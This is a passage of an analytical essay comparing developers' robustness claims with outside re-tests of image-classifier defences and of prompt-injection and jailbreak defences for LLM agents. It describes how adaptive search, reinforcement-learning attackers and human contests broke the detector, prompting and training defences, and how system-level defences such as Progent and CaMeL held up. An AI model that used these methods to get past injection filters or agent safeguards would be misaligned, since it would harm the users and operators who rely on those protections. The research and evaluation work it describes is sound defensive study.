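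Defences with a random component did much worse. Croce and Hein adjusted AutoAttack to average over the randomness and obtained nine results for models from three papers. In all nine, accuracy was lower than the developers had reported, by a median of 22.6 points. For six of these results, Croce and Hein had to estimate the developers' figures from published tables, so the exact gaps are less certain.

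### Objections to AutoAttack as a yardstick

AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. For one version of k-Winners Take All, its developers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, while AutoAttack measured 18.5%. When Croce and colleagues later restarted the random-search attack 30 times instead of once, accuracy fell to 7.4%, so the first re-test had found about three quarters of the gap. The gaps measured for the 49 models are therefore minimums, and tailored attacks might have widened some of them. Tramèr and colleagues maintain that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. AutoAttack's results suggest that automation can expose many bad defences, without showing that it can confirm a defence is good.

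Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that AutoAttack is unrealistically strong, altering images so heavily that a simple detector can recognise them. On CIFAR-10, every AutoAttack image fooled an ordinary classifier, but one version of their detector missed only 0.33% of these images. It missed 40.67% of the images from an older attack that makes smaller changes. AutoAttack's images also became easier to detect at higher resolutions, so results on tiny CIFAR-10 pictures may not apply to full-sized photographs.

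The point about resolution is reasonable, but the argument from detection is weaker because AutoAttack was not designed to evade a detector. The Odds are Odd also detected most adversarial images until Tramèr and colleagues adapted their attack to it. To show that a detector makes AutoAttack's images harmless in practice, Lorenz and colleagues would need to test the detector against an attacker who knows about it.

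A more basic limitation is that real attackers may rotate an image, put a sticker on an object or make some other change that the 8-step limit does not cover. Croce and colleagues accept that resistance to small pixel changes is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. Tests within this limit can still show that developers overstated that resistance, even if it is a poor guide to security in practice.

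### What leaderboards changed

Croce and colleagues built AutoAttack into RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. Edoardo Debenedetti, who later led the work on AgentDojo, co-founded the leaderboard. Developers submit a trained model, and the organisers run AutoAttack on it themselves. They may temporarily list a model using the developers' own AutoAttack result, but mark it as unverified. If anyone finds a stronger attack, the leaderboard also shows the model's lower accuracy under that attack. AutoAttack issues a warning when its random search does noticeably better than its gradient attacks, since this suggests that the gradients are misleading.

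RobustBench's organisers exclude defences that have zero gradients, have random components or run an optimisation procedure on each image, because standard attacks cannot test these reliably. The exclusions make the rankings more trustworthy, but a developer with an excluded design still has to find someone to write a tailored attack. In late 2025 the organisers still listed these restrictions on the project page. They also invited outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, because developers can gradually fit their defences to any fixed test.

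The gap between developers' and organisers' figures almost disappeared for the leading entries on the leaderboard. In a 2021 update, Croce and colleagues listed a top model with 66.58% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Its developers had run AutoAttack and a further attack, and reported 66.56%. The developers of the next two models also reported slightly lower figures than the organisers did. Figures are more likely to agree when both sides run the same attack, so this doesn't prove that the models were as robust as the figures suggest. But on the leaderboard, at least, developers could no longer look better by choosing a weaker attack.

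Developers can still vary the test in their own papers. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits one of AutoAttack's four attacks, uses a quarter of the test images, and reports figures about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. The paper discloses this and applies the same shortened test to competing defences. Because there is a shared standard, readers can see the shortcut and its approximate effect.

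Robust accuracy has continued to improve under the common test. The best CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's 2020 results reached 59.53%, while the best in Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) reaches 75.28%. Bunzel counts 186 models across four of the leaderboard's tracks, including 98 in the main CIFAR-10 track. The newest models in that track date from 2024, which suggests fewer researchers are now competing there.

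Developers who use a standard attack can still leave out how much their defence reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel points out that they normally report their own model's accuracy on these images but seldom give an undefended classifier's. The 98 defended models averaged 87.49% on unaltered images, compared with 99.50% for the best undefended classifier. Part of that difference comes from the defended models' older or smaller designs. Compared with undefended classifiers of the same or a similar design, they were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate.

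## Twelve language-model defences re-attacked in 2025

AutoAttack is a standard attack for testing image classifiers, but language models have no equivalent. Nasr and colleagues also found no common test procedure when they re-tested twelve language-model defences. Where they could, they kept the benchmark each defence's developers had used and replaced the attacks. They released the results in October 2025, and the USENIX Security conference published them in 2026.

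Ten of the twelve defences are meant to stop prompt injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, to stop jailbreaks. The team picked the twelve to cover many techniques, so their failure rate may not hold for defences in general. The same caveat applies to the thirteen image defences attacked in 2020.

### How the twelve defences work

Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching and RPO are prompting defences. Spotlighting marks untrusted material, for instance by putting a symbol between its words. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. RPO adds a short string of text that an optimisation program has found to encourage refusals.

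Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign all defend a model by training it. Circuit Breakers disrupts the model's internal activity when it starts to produce something harmful. StruQ uses reserved markers to separate the user's instructions from outside data, and trains the model to ignore any instructions in the data. Meta-SecAlign trains the model to prefer answers that ignore injected text.

The remaining six are detectors. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor scan text for signs of an attack. DataSentinel has a second model repeat a secret key while processing the suspect text, and flags the text if the model fails to repeat the key. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from injected text.

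### What the developers had tested

In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested their own defence against a static attack they had built themselves. They generated 1,000 documents containing variations on one simple injection, which told the model to reply with a single keyword. Spotlighting cut the attack's success rate from over 50% to below 2%. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model abandoned its task completely, though they found the same trends with a looser rule. AgentDojo is stricter on defences, because it counts an attack as successful even if the agent also finishes the user's task.

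Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, tested their defence, RPO, on attacks they chose themselves. They optimised it against the three attacks in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and then measured how well it stopped the same three. In the abstract, they report attack success rates of 6% on GPT-4 and 0% on Llama-2. But none of the three attacks had succeeded more than 4% of the time on Llama-2 without a defence. They also tried six attacks from another benchmark, HarmBench, including four that RPO had not been optimised against. With RPO, the average success rate on GPT-4 fell only from 19.2% to 15.7%.

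HarmBench was also the main test for Circuit Breakers, and three of the defence's developers had helped create HarmBench. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) used some of HarmBench's strongest attacks and added others, including three that require special access to the model. The attacks' average success rate was 3.8% on a Llama-3 model and 9.8% on a Mistral model.

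One of these kinds of attack changes the numbers that represent the input inside the model, so the attacker doesn't have to find words that work. The developers' version succeeded 9.6% of the time on Llama-3 and 15.7% on Mistral. A month later, an outsider made a few simple changes and reached 100% (Schwinn, 2024, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*). Zou and colleagues call this kind of attacker unrealistically strong, and Schwinn accepts that the result may not carry over to ordinary attacks. Still, both tests used the same defence and type of attack, so the gap mainly reflects how well each tester carried out the attack.

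In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) tested their own defence against a wider range of attacks. Hand-written injections succeeded at most 2% of the time. The team also adapted two automated jailbreak attacks to prompt injection. One succeeded 9% of the time on a Llama model and 36% on a Mistral model, and the other, which used gradients, succeeded 58% and 56% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also designed an attack specifically for StruQ. They looked for altered versions of its markers that would get past its filter and still fool the model, but the best of these worked only 1% of the time. An attack tailored to a defence should do at least as well as a general one. This one did much worse, so it probably targeted the wrong part of the defence. The developers of the thermometer encoding had a similar warning sign in 2018, when a weaker attacker did better than their white-box attack.

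Meta-SecAlign's developers used AgentDojo's standard static attack for their main agent test. They say they chose it because it had the highest success rate of the benchmark's attacks, both on the public leaderboard and in their own tests. The attack succeeded 1.9% of the time in a test that also had sandwiching switched on.

According to Nasr and colleagues, the developers of PIGuard and MELON also tested on AgentDojo, and PromptGuard's developers relied on a fixed set of known attacks. DataSentinel's developers reported that it missed almost no attacks on OpenPromptInject, a benchmark that four of the five developers had helped write. Their tests included a gradient attack and some attacks adapted to the detector.

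### The new attackers

The new attacks all follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, scores the defended system's response, keeps the most promising text and tries again. For each defence, the team used the attack it expected to work best.

The attacks on agents relied mainly on automated search. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote eight new injections at a time, based on earlier attempts, the agent's responses and a score from 1 to 10 given by another model. For attacks on detectors, its input also included the detector's confidence that the text was an attack. It could make up to 800 queries in each scenario. The team ran the search on 80 AgentDojo samples from the Slack, travel and workspace settings, and left out the banking setting because they considered it less realistic.

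For RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and DataSentinel, the team trained an attacking model with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The attacking model had no safety training and had access to the methods section of the paper describing the defence. It had 32 sessions of five attempts on each sample. Its score depended partly on the probability the target model assigned to the desired answer, which people who use a model over the internet often cannot see. The team also ran a white-box gradient attack on RPO.

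Human attackers competed in an online contest with more than 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes. They typed injections into a web page and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Shorter successful injections earned more points, so attackers had a reason to keep refining ones that already worked.

Automated scores can mislead, so the team checked successful attacks by hand. The program attacking StruQ, for example, learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase, which was not evidence that the defence had failed. Without this check, outsiders who want to break a defence could count failed attacks as successes.

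### Results for all twelve

The table compares the earlier results with the results under adaptive attack. Nasr and colleagues, who did not develop the defences, produced the earlier results for sandwiching, MELON and the four text scanners by running AgentDojo's standard static attack.

| Defence | Attacks in the earlier test | Earlier success rate | Adaptive success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | self-built, static | under 2% | 99% |
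| Prompt sandwiching | standard static, run by outsiders | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | self-chosen | 0% to 6% | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | self-chosen, with three extra attacks | 3.8% to 9.8% | 100% |
| StruQ | self-built, static | 2% or less | 100% |
| StruQ | self-chosen, automated | 9% to 58% | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | standard static, chosen by developers | 1.9% | 96% |
| Protect AI | standard static, run by outsiders | 15% | 90% |
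| PromptGuard | standard static, run by outsiders | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | standard static, run by outsiders | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | standard static, run by outsiders | 28% | 90% |
| DataSentinel | adaptive and gradient, on a largely self-built benchmark | near zero | over 80% |
| MELON | standard static, run by outsiders | 23% | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

The adaptive figures for Spotlighting, sandwiching and the four text scanners are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and MELON's are for Llama 3.3. DataSentinel's figure is an accuracy score, not strictly an attack success rate. The attacker had to get past the detector and make the model do a different task, which the model did with over 80% accuracy, about as well as it would have with no defence.

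The search also had up to 800 tries per scenario, while the static attack had one. Against an undefended agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search needed a median of 13 queries. A rate near 100% therefore means that an attacker who can keep trying and see the results will eventually find an injection that works, not that most injections work.

A criminal who plants text in a stranger's email usually can't watch the agent respond or know what the user will ask it to do, but may be able to test the attack on a copy of the same product. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. Their results are a fair test of claims that a defence is robust, but they overstate the risk from someone who gets one blind attempt.

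### Comparing like with like

Only six of the twelve defences in the table have an earlier figure from their own developers. Outsiders ran both tests on the other six, so the gap between those results can show that adaptive attacks are stronger than static ones, but not that developers report lower attack success rates than outsiders do.

Meta-SecAlign offers the cleanest comparison, because both teams ran the same static attack on it. With sandwiching on, the developers found a success rate of 1.9% and the outsiders found 4%, or three of 80 samples. If the true rate were 1.9%, three or more successes in 80 samples would still occur by chance about one time in five. The adaptive search then succeeded 99% of the time. The result therefore depended far more on the attack than on who ran it. However, the developers chose to rely on a static attack for their main agent test.

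The Spotlighting comparison is less fair to the developers. Hines and colleagues tested three versions. The simplest, which puts special symbols at the beginning and end of the untrusted text, only halved the attack success rate, from about 60%. They advised against it because an attacker who knew the symbols could easily bypass it. The figure of under 2% came from the stronger versions. Nasr and colleagues describe Spotlighting as marking text with special delimiters, which sounds like the version its developers advised against. If so, the gap is closer to 70 points than to 97.

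The stronger versions might have failed too. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that Spotlighting works mainly by breaking up the words of an injection, which makes the model less likely to recognise them as a command. An attacker who can keep rewording the injection might well get around that. The paper came from a Google DeepMind group that included several members of the 2025 team.

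Outsiders can also choose comparisons that flatter their own attacks. Nasr and colleagues write that static attacks on Spotlighting and sandwiching had success rates as low as 1%, compared with over 95% for their own attack. The 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to the Meta-SecAlign model, where the static attack succeeded only 5% of the time even without it. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so a standard static test would have been enough to show that Spotlighting did very little for that model.

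Some developers had already published worse figures than the ones they emphasised. Besides StruQ's 58%, Zhou and colleagues reported that hand-written jailbreaks succeeded 70% of the time against RPO on Vicuna, an older model with little safety training. The highest attack success rate reported for Circuit Breakers was 23.3%, compared with an average of 9.8% on the same model. The highest rate in a paper is more useful to readers than the average or the one in the abstract. For StruQ on Llama, using the highest rate reduces the gap between the developers' result and the 2025 re-attack from about 98 points to 42.

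### Did the defences help at all?

The 2025 study also ran the adaptive search on undefended agents, which shows how much protection each defence added. The table gives results for two models. Lower usefulness on ordinary tasks is a drawback of the defence, and more queries mean more work for the attacker.

| Defence | User tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median queries to first success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive success rate, GPT-5 Mini |
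|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 14 | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 30 | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 21 | 75% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 46 | 49% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 22 | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 20 | 71% |

PIGuard was the hardest to beat on Gemini, where it lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks from 100% to 71%. But it nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. A detector that flags much harmless text will stop some attacks too, so part of PIGuard's apparent robustness may come from blocking too much.

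Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences offered no improvement over an undefended model. This is true on Gemini but looks too strong for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting lowered the success rate from 75% to 47% with no loss of usefulness. With 80 samples, a 28-point difference is too large to be sampling error alone. But the team says that results vary a lot between runs of the search. They also expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini most of the time too, an expectation they did not test.

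AgentDojo's standard static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. A developer who tested a new filter on this model with that attack could therefore truthfully report an attack success rate of 0%, even if the filter did nothing.

### People against automated search

People and the automated search both attacked the same 29 scenarios. The static attack succeeded in none of them and the search in 69%, while each scenario had at least one person who succeeded. However, hundreds of people could try each scenario, and the search's result comes from a single run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two succeeded in fewer than the search.

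The success rate per submission was much lower. Most rates in the competition were below 10%, although 43.7% of submissions got past Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Flash in one Slack scenario. Many entrants were beginners, and some may have submitted the same text repeatedly. For GPT-5 in one travel scenario, the rate rounds to 0.0%. The team reports that people succeeded in every challenge. If that includes this one, they needed more than 2,000 submissions per success on average.

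For five defences, the organisers ran each scenario on six model configurations with and without the defence. In 17 of these 30 pairs, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the defence on. The defences are unlikely to have made the agents easier to attack. Participants chose which challenges to enter, and some may have reused what they had learned on an undefended agent. Because the organisers did not assign participants at random, the competition is good evidence that people can break these defences but poor evidence of how much a defence slows them down.

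MELON is a partial exception. Attacks succeeded less often with MELON in five of its six pairs, and on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro the success rate fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. MELON may have made attacks considerably harder, but it can't be called secure, because entrants still found 69 successful injections.

### The attackers' own ties

Some of the attackers had links to the defences. Chawin Sitawarin co-wrote StruQ, and the paper cites Sander Schulhoff for prompt sandwiching. If they had been protecting their own work, these two defences would probably have done better than the rest, but StruQ failed in every case and sandwiching in 95%. Milad Nasr ran all the reinforcement-learning experiments, including the attack on StruQ, so Sitawarin did not test his own defence. Several of the attackers were employees of Google, which sells Model Armor, but Model Armor did no better than most of the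 other defences.

The choice of defences is a bigger concern. Five of the team (Nicholas Carlini, Jamie Hayes, Ilia Shumailov, Andreas Terzis and Florian Tramèr) had co-written CaMeL, a system-level defence that the team did not test. The team's stated reason is that in CaMeL and similar designs, the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so the attack could not have succeeded in most of the 80 samples. They say that such defences suit only some tasks, and that a fair test would need different scenarios.

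This explanation is reasonable, but it means the study left out the type of defence most likely to survive. The study broke all twelve defences it tested, but this result applies only to defences that rely on a model or detector to recognise an attack. It does not show that every defence against prompt injection fails, or that CaMeL is secure.

Several developers of the broken defences were also experienced attackers. David Wagner, who helped break the image defences in 2018, co-wrote both StruQ and Meta-SecAlign. Andy Zou, the first author on Circuit Breakers, had invented a widely used gradient attack with Carlini and Nasr. Expertise in attacking evidently doesn't guarantee that people will break their own defences. It may have made them more candid, since StruQ's 58% came from the gradient attack.

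### Other re-tests

Six months earlier, a separate team had reached a similar conclusion. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) attacked eight defences for agents and got past all of them, with success rates consistently above 50%. Two of the team's four members, Qiusi Zhan and Daniel Kang, had helped create InjecAgent, a benchmark of injection attacks on agents, so they had an interest in the subject but not in any particular defence failing. The team's result makes it less likely that the findings on the twelve defences depend on the resources of large AI companies.

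Yuqi Jia and five colleagues also re-examined existing defences in *A critical evaluation of defenses against prompt injection attacks* (2026). The six include all five developers of DataSentinel, so people who build defences also helped to set a standard for testing them. Narisetty and colleagues based their test protocol on this paper and the one by Nasr and colleagues. The protocol requires an attacker who knows the defence's rules and optimises the attack against them, and it measures how much ordinary work the agent can still do.

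An adaptive attack can still be weak. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reused the 80 AgentDojo scenarios from 2025 to compare automated attackers. An attack from an existing toolkit succeeded in two of the 80, and giving it more turns did not seem to help. The paper's own attacker succeeded in six within 25 queries. The 2025 search had up to 800 queries, so the results are not directly comparable. But a developer who had stopped after the toolkit's attack could have reported a 2.5% success rate under adaptive attack.

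### How the developers responded

Meta-SecAlign's developers have accepted the result in a revised version of their paper, where they cite the 2025 study and write that their model, like other existing defences, "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks". They also report that their own gradient attack succeeded 47.1% of the time on a different benchmark. They still present the training method as useful because it lowers the success rate of many simpler attacks while leaving the model almost as capable as before.

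Other developers had included warnings from the start. *SecAlign* (2024), which describes the predecessor of Meta-SecAlign, states that its developers do not regard the defence as a standalone solution. Chen and colleagues wrote that StruQ was not yet fully secure, and Zhou and colleagues warned that future attacks might break RPO. Hines and colleagues discussed how an informed attacker could defeat each version of Spotlighting and suggested changing the marks at random, but they tested the defence only against the simple keyword attack. The warnings were accurate, but a reader who saw only the success rates in the abstracts would have missed most of them.

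Three of StruQ's four developers, including Sitawarin and Wagner, have since worked on a new defence called SecPO. It uses adversarial training, the approach that held up best when outsiders attacked the image defences in 2018.

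## Agent defences tested by their authors and by others in 2026

The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke in 2025 depend on a model or a detector to resist an attack. System-level defences limit the agent's actions instead. Outside teams tested two of the best known, CaMeL and Progent, in 2026.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and nine co-authors introduced in 2025, splits the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads untrusted text, for instance to find a date in an email, but cannot call any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call against written policies. A policy might forbid a payment to an account number that came from a stranger's email. Progent leaves the agent unchanged and puts a checker between it and its tools. A language model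 reads the user's request and writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with which inputs, and the checker, which is ordinary code, enforces them. The model can also loosen the rules during the task, because an agent often has to read a document to find out what to do next. An attacker can't fool the checker, but might still fool the model that writes its rules.

### Progent in three sets of hands

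Progent's developers reported that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. They also attacked the model that updates the rules, in a simulation where the user automatically approved its changes. According to Narisetty and colleagues, those attacks succeeded between about 0.5% and 4.2% of the time with GPT-4o.

Narisetty and colleagues, who work at the security company LaunchSafe, then tested Progent using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the writer of the rules. They used the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings and ran everything three times. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. They also wrote one adaptive attack by hand, designed to convince the rule-writing model that the harmful action was already authorised. It succeeded 2.6% of the time.

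These averages include the workspace setting, where no injection worked on the small model even without a defence. Excluding that setting, the three averages are 38.7%, 6.4% and 4.0%.

The tailored attack did worse than the generic one, which was also a warning sign in the StruQ developers' own test. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the gentler wording aimed at the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey, but they did not check this by running the same attack on an undefended agent. Their own protocol calls for automated optimisation against the defence, but they used only a single hand-written template. They acknowledge that the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

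LaunchSafe also builds its own security tools on the same principle as Progent, so its researchers had a stake in system-level defences performing well, though not in Progent itself.

The third test comes from Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, who used an automated adaptive attack.

| Tester | Agent model | No defence, static attack | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
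|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent's developers | GPT-4o (adaptive attacks) | 39.9% | 1.0% | about 0.5% to 4.2% |
| Narisetty and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% | 8.2% | 7.7% |

The three teams used different agents, adaptive attacks and rule-writing models, so the last column is not evidence of a steady decline in Progent's performance. The settings also differed. Narisetty and colleagues left out travel, where the small model got stuck in long loops, and Ma and colleagues left out workspace.

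Dividing the static attack success rate with Progent by the rate without it partly adjusts for how easily each agent is fooled. By this measure, 2.5% of the successful attacks remained in the developers' test, 16% in LaunchSafe's and 14% in the third. The choice of model alone could explain the developers' apparent advantage, since the third team's results for other agents were 3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 26% on GPT-5.4-mini. Every tester measured a success rate below 9% with Progent on AgentDojo, and the robustness gap in percentage points is far smaller than for most of the defences broken in 2025.

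The testers disagree more about how much Progent hinders the agent. In LaunchSafe's test, the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls. Ma and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini completed 63.2% of ordinary tasks with Progent and 66.7% without it, a difference of two tasks out of 57. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4o write the rules, which may explain much of the disagreement, since a small model is more likely to forbid a tool that the agent needs.

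### A small-budget attacker against ten defences

AutoDojo is a program that adapts injections to an agent's defence. It first scores existing injections against the defended agent. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then analyses why the five best injections so far worked or failed, and writes a new one. After six rounds, AutoDojo returns the best new injection.

The attacker does not know which defence is in place and sees only how often each text succeeds. A text's score is the number of times the agent carries out the attacker's goal across all the user requests that lead it to read the text. Ma and colleagues chose this score because someone who plants text in a hotel review doesn't know who will read it, so one text has to work for many different requests. The attackers in the 2025 study had far more queries and could see the agent's responses, so AutoDojo is a much weaker but more realistic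 opponent.

The team tested ten defences with five agent models on 389 AgentDojo cases. Four of the defences have not yet been explained. Reminder adds a sentence telling the agent to ignore instructions in the text that follows. DataFilter is a trained model that deletes injected instructions. DRIFT plans a sequence of tool calls from the user's request and has a model check any departure from the plan. ROPE tracks where each sensitive input to a tool came from and blocks the call if the source is untrusted. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini.

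| Defence | Family | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack | AutoDojo | Developers who also wrote *AutoDojo* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% | |
| Reminder | prompting | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% | none |
| Spotlighting | prompting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% | none |
| PromptGuard | filter | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% | none |
| PIGuard | filter | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% | two |
| Protect AI | filter | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% | none |
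| DataFilter | filter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% | none |
| Progent | system-level | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% | none |
| DRIFT | system-level | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% | two |
| CaMeL | system-level | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | none |
| ROPE | system-level | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% | four |

PIGuard had the largest change. It stopped every static attack, but AutoDojo got past it in 28.0% of cases, and the stronger attackers of 2025 had a 71% success rate against it on a different model. The attack success rate against DRIFT more than doubled but stayed low, with successful attacks rising from about 10 cases to 25.

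In several rows AutoDojo did worse than the static attack. Ma and colleagues required the final text to differ from all the attacks the program started with, to measure what adaptation adds. A real attacker would use whichever text worked best, so the higher of the two rates is the safer minimum estimate of attack success. Another reason to treat the rates for Progent and DRIFT as minimums is that, to save money, the team tuned the attacks against versions that used a cheaper supporting model and then measured success against versions that used GPT-4o.

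Almost any defence would look excellent on Claude Haiku 4.5, because even with no defence the static attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time and AutoDojo 1.8%.

CaMeL was the most secure defence overall, with attacks succeeding at most 1.8% of the time on any of the five models. But it also caused the largest loss of usefulness on four of them. With GPT-4o-mini, it completed 15 of the 57 ordinary tasks, compared with 38 for the undefended agent. Its developers had reported a much smaller loss with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from 84% of tasks to 77%. Weaker models probably lose more, because CaMeL needs the model to write a correct program before it has seen any of the data. However, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which completed 89.5% of tasks undefended, also fell to 38.6%. The outside test therefore supported the developers on security but cast doubt on their figure for usefulness.

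Low usefulness can also make a defence look more secure than it is. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAISED* that a model that stops calling tools or gives up early offers an attacker fewer opportunities. CaMeL's 0.0% may be partly due to tasks in which it didn't get far enough to be at risk.

More rounds raised AutoDojo's success rate against PIGuard only slightly, from 26.0% after two rounds to 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. The rate fell to 23.4% when the attacking model could see which texts PIGuard had caught and what scores it had given them. An ideal attacker could ignore unhelpful information, so the fall points to a flaw in the search, or perhaps to chance, since the team ran each version once. Ma and colleagues think the model concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote texts that the agent then ignored. LaunchSafe's hand-written attack probably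 failed in a similar way.

The wording of the user's request also affects the results. When the request names the action and supplies all the details, an injection has to divert the agent from a clear task, but when it tells the agent to do whatever a document asks, the attacker's text can pass as part of the job. Against GPT-4o-mini protected by PIGuard, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases of the first type and 54.2% of the second. The second figure is imprecise because it rests on 24 cases from four user tasks, but the difference suggests that developers could make a filter look better by testing it only on precise requests.

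The system-level defences mostly avoided this problem. Ma and colleagues report attack success rates of 11% or less against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE for every type of request on the three models in the main part of their paper. In an appendix, they report that AutoDojo got past Progent on DeepSeek-v4-Flash in 5 of the 24 cases where a document determined what the agent should do.

### When outside text contains real instructions

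In most AgentDojo tasks, a defence loses little by treating every instruction in an email or web page as hostile. AgentDyn, a benchmark that Hao Li and colleagues released in 2026, includes tasks that the agent can finish only by following instructions in outside text, such as a bill that explains how to pay it. Its 60 user tasks involve GitHub, shopping and everyday errands.

In Ma and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o-mini on this benchmark, Progent completed 4 of the 60 tasks, compared with 28 for an undefended agent. The static attack still succeeded 15.2% of the time and AutoDojo 12.7%. Changing the benchmark therefore hurt Progent's results far more than changing the attack did. DRIFT held attack success to 7.7% but completed only 11 tasks. PIGuard had stopped all the static attacks on AgentDojo but let through 6.6% of them on this benchmark, and AutoDojo raised this to 14.8%.

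AgentDyn reported that CaMeL completed no ordinary tasks, completed no tasks under attack and allowed no successful attacks. CaMeL needs detailed policies for each new setting, and Ma and colleagues gave this as their reason for not testing it on AgentDyn. The results may therefore reflect missing policies more than a fault in the design. Ranking defences by attack success rate alone would still put CaMeL first, even though it completed no tasks.

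Two newer defences did better. With ROPE, GPT-4o-mini completed 26 tasks, and AutoDojo succeeded 2.9% of the time. With RAISED, a training defence, Gemma completed 60.0% of the tasks, compared with 61.7% undefended, and the success rate of static attacks fell from 53.4% to 1.6%. RAISED's developers ran that test themselves, and ROPE's result is not fully independent either.

### Outside testers with defences of their own

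Four of the six people who wrote *AutoDojo* also developed ROPE. Two of them, Ning Zhang and Chaowei Xiao, helped develop DRIFT and PIGuard, and three helped create AgentDyn. The paper does not mention this overlap, though readers can work it out from the reference list. *AutoDojo* is an outside test of CaMeL and Progent, and partly a self-test of ROPE, DRIFT and PIGuard.

The results are mixed evidence of allegiance bias. Ma and colleagues present PIGuard as their clearest example of a defence that fails and criticise DRIFT for its loss of usefulness, which they would be unlikely to do if they were protecting all their own work. However, ROPE, the newest of the three, does very well. They report that it and CaMeL gave the strongest robustness they saw, and CaMeL's low usefulness makes ROPE look like the practical choice.

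The paper's wording also favours ROPE slightly more than its data justify. It says ROPE and Progent reduce usefulness by no more than 7 points. This is true for the three main models, but on GPT-5.4-mini ROPE reduced usefulness by 10.5 points. The paper also describes ROPE as the only effective defence that avoids a substantial loss of usefulness on AgentDyn. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, the agent completed 22 of the 60 tasks undefended and 15 with ROPE, a loss of nearly a third. The paper reports all these figures. Cochrane's reviewers found a similar problem in sponsored drug trials, where conclusions matched the results less often than in independent trials.

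*PromptArmor* has three authors who had helped develop DataSentinel, a defence that missed almost no attacks in its developers' own tests. In the PromptArmor team's tests on AgentDojo, DataSentinel missed 48.8% of the texts that contained an injection, while PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 missed 0.1%.

In both papers, researchers published poor results for their own earlier defences and good results for their latest. Developers may be biased mainly towards the defence they are currently promoting, in which case testing their own older work is only weak evidence of neutrality. However, two papers are limited evidence, and a newer defence may do better because its developers learned from the old one's failures.

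Stating the shared authorship would take one sentence and show readers which comparisons to check, but it would not correct a biased choice of settings. The settings in the AutoDojo tests are somewhat reassuring for CaMeL, because the team used the CaMeL developers' own code and policies. They are less reassuring for Spotlighting, because the team tested the version that Spotlighting's developers had advised against.

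Outside testers can also have an allegiance to their own attack. Ma and colleagues compared AutoDojo with four other adaptive attacks, giving each as many trials as AutoDojo used in its six rounds. AutoDojo was the most successful against every defence except DRIFT and ROPE, and on ROPE it tied with another attack. But two of the other attacks have to train an attacking model first, and the budget was smaller than their developers recommend. To its credit, the team then ran a fairer comparison, giving those two their published budgets. Both improved against nearly every defence, one of them substantially, and AutoDojo remained the strongest against eight.

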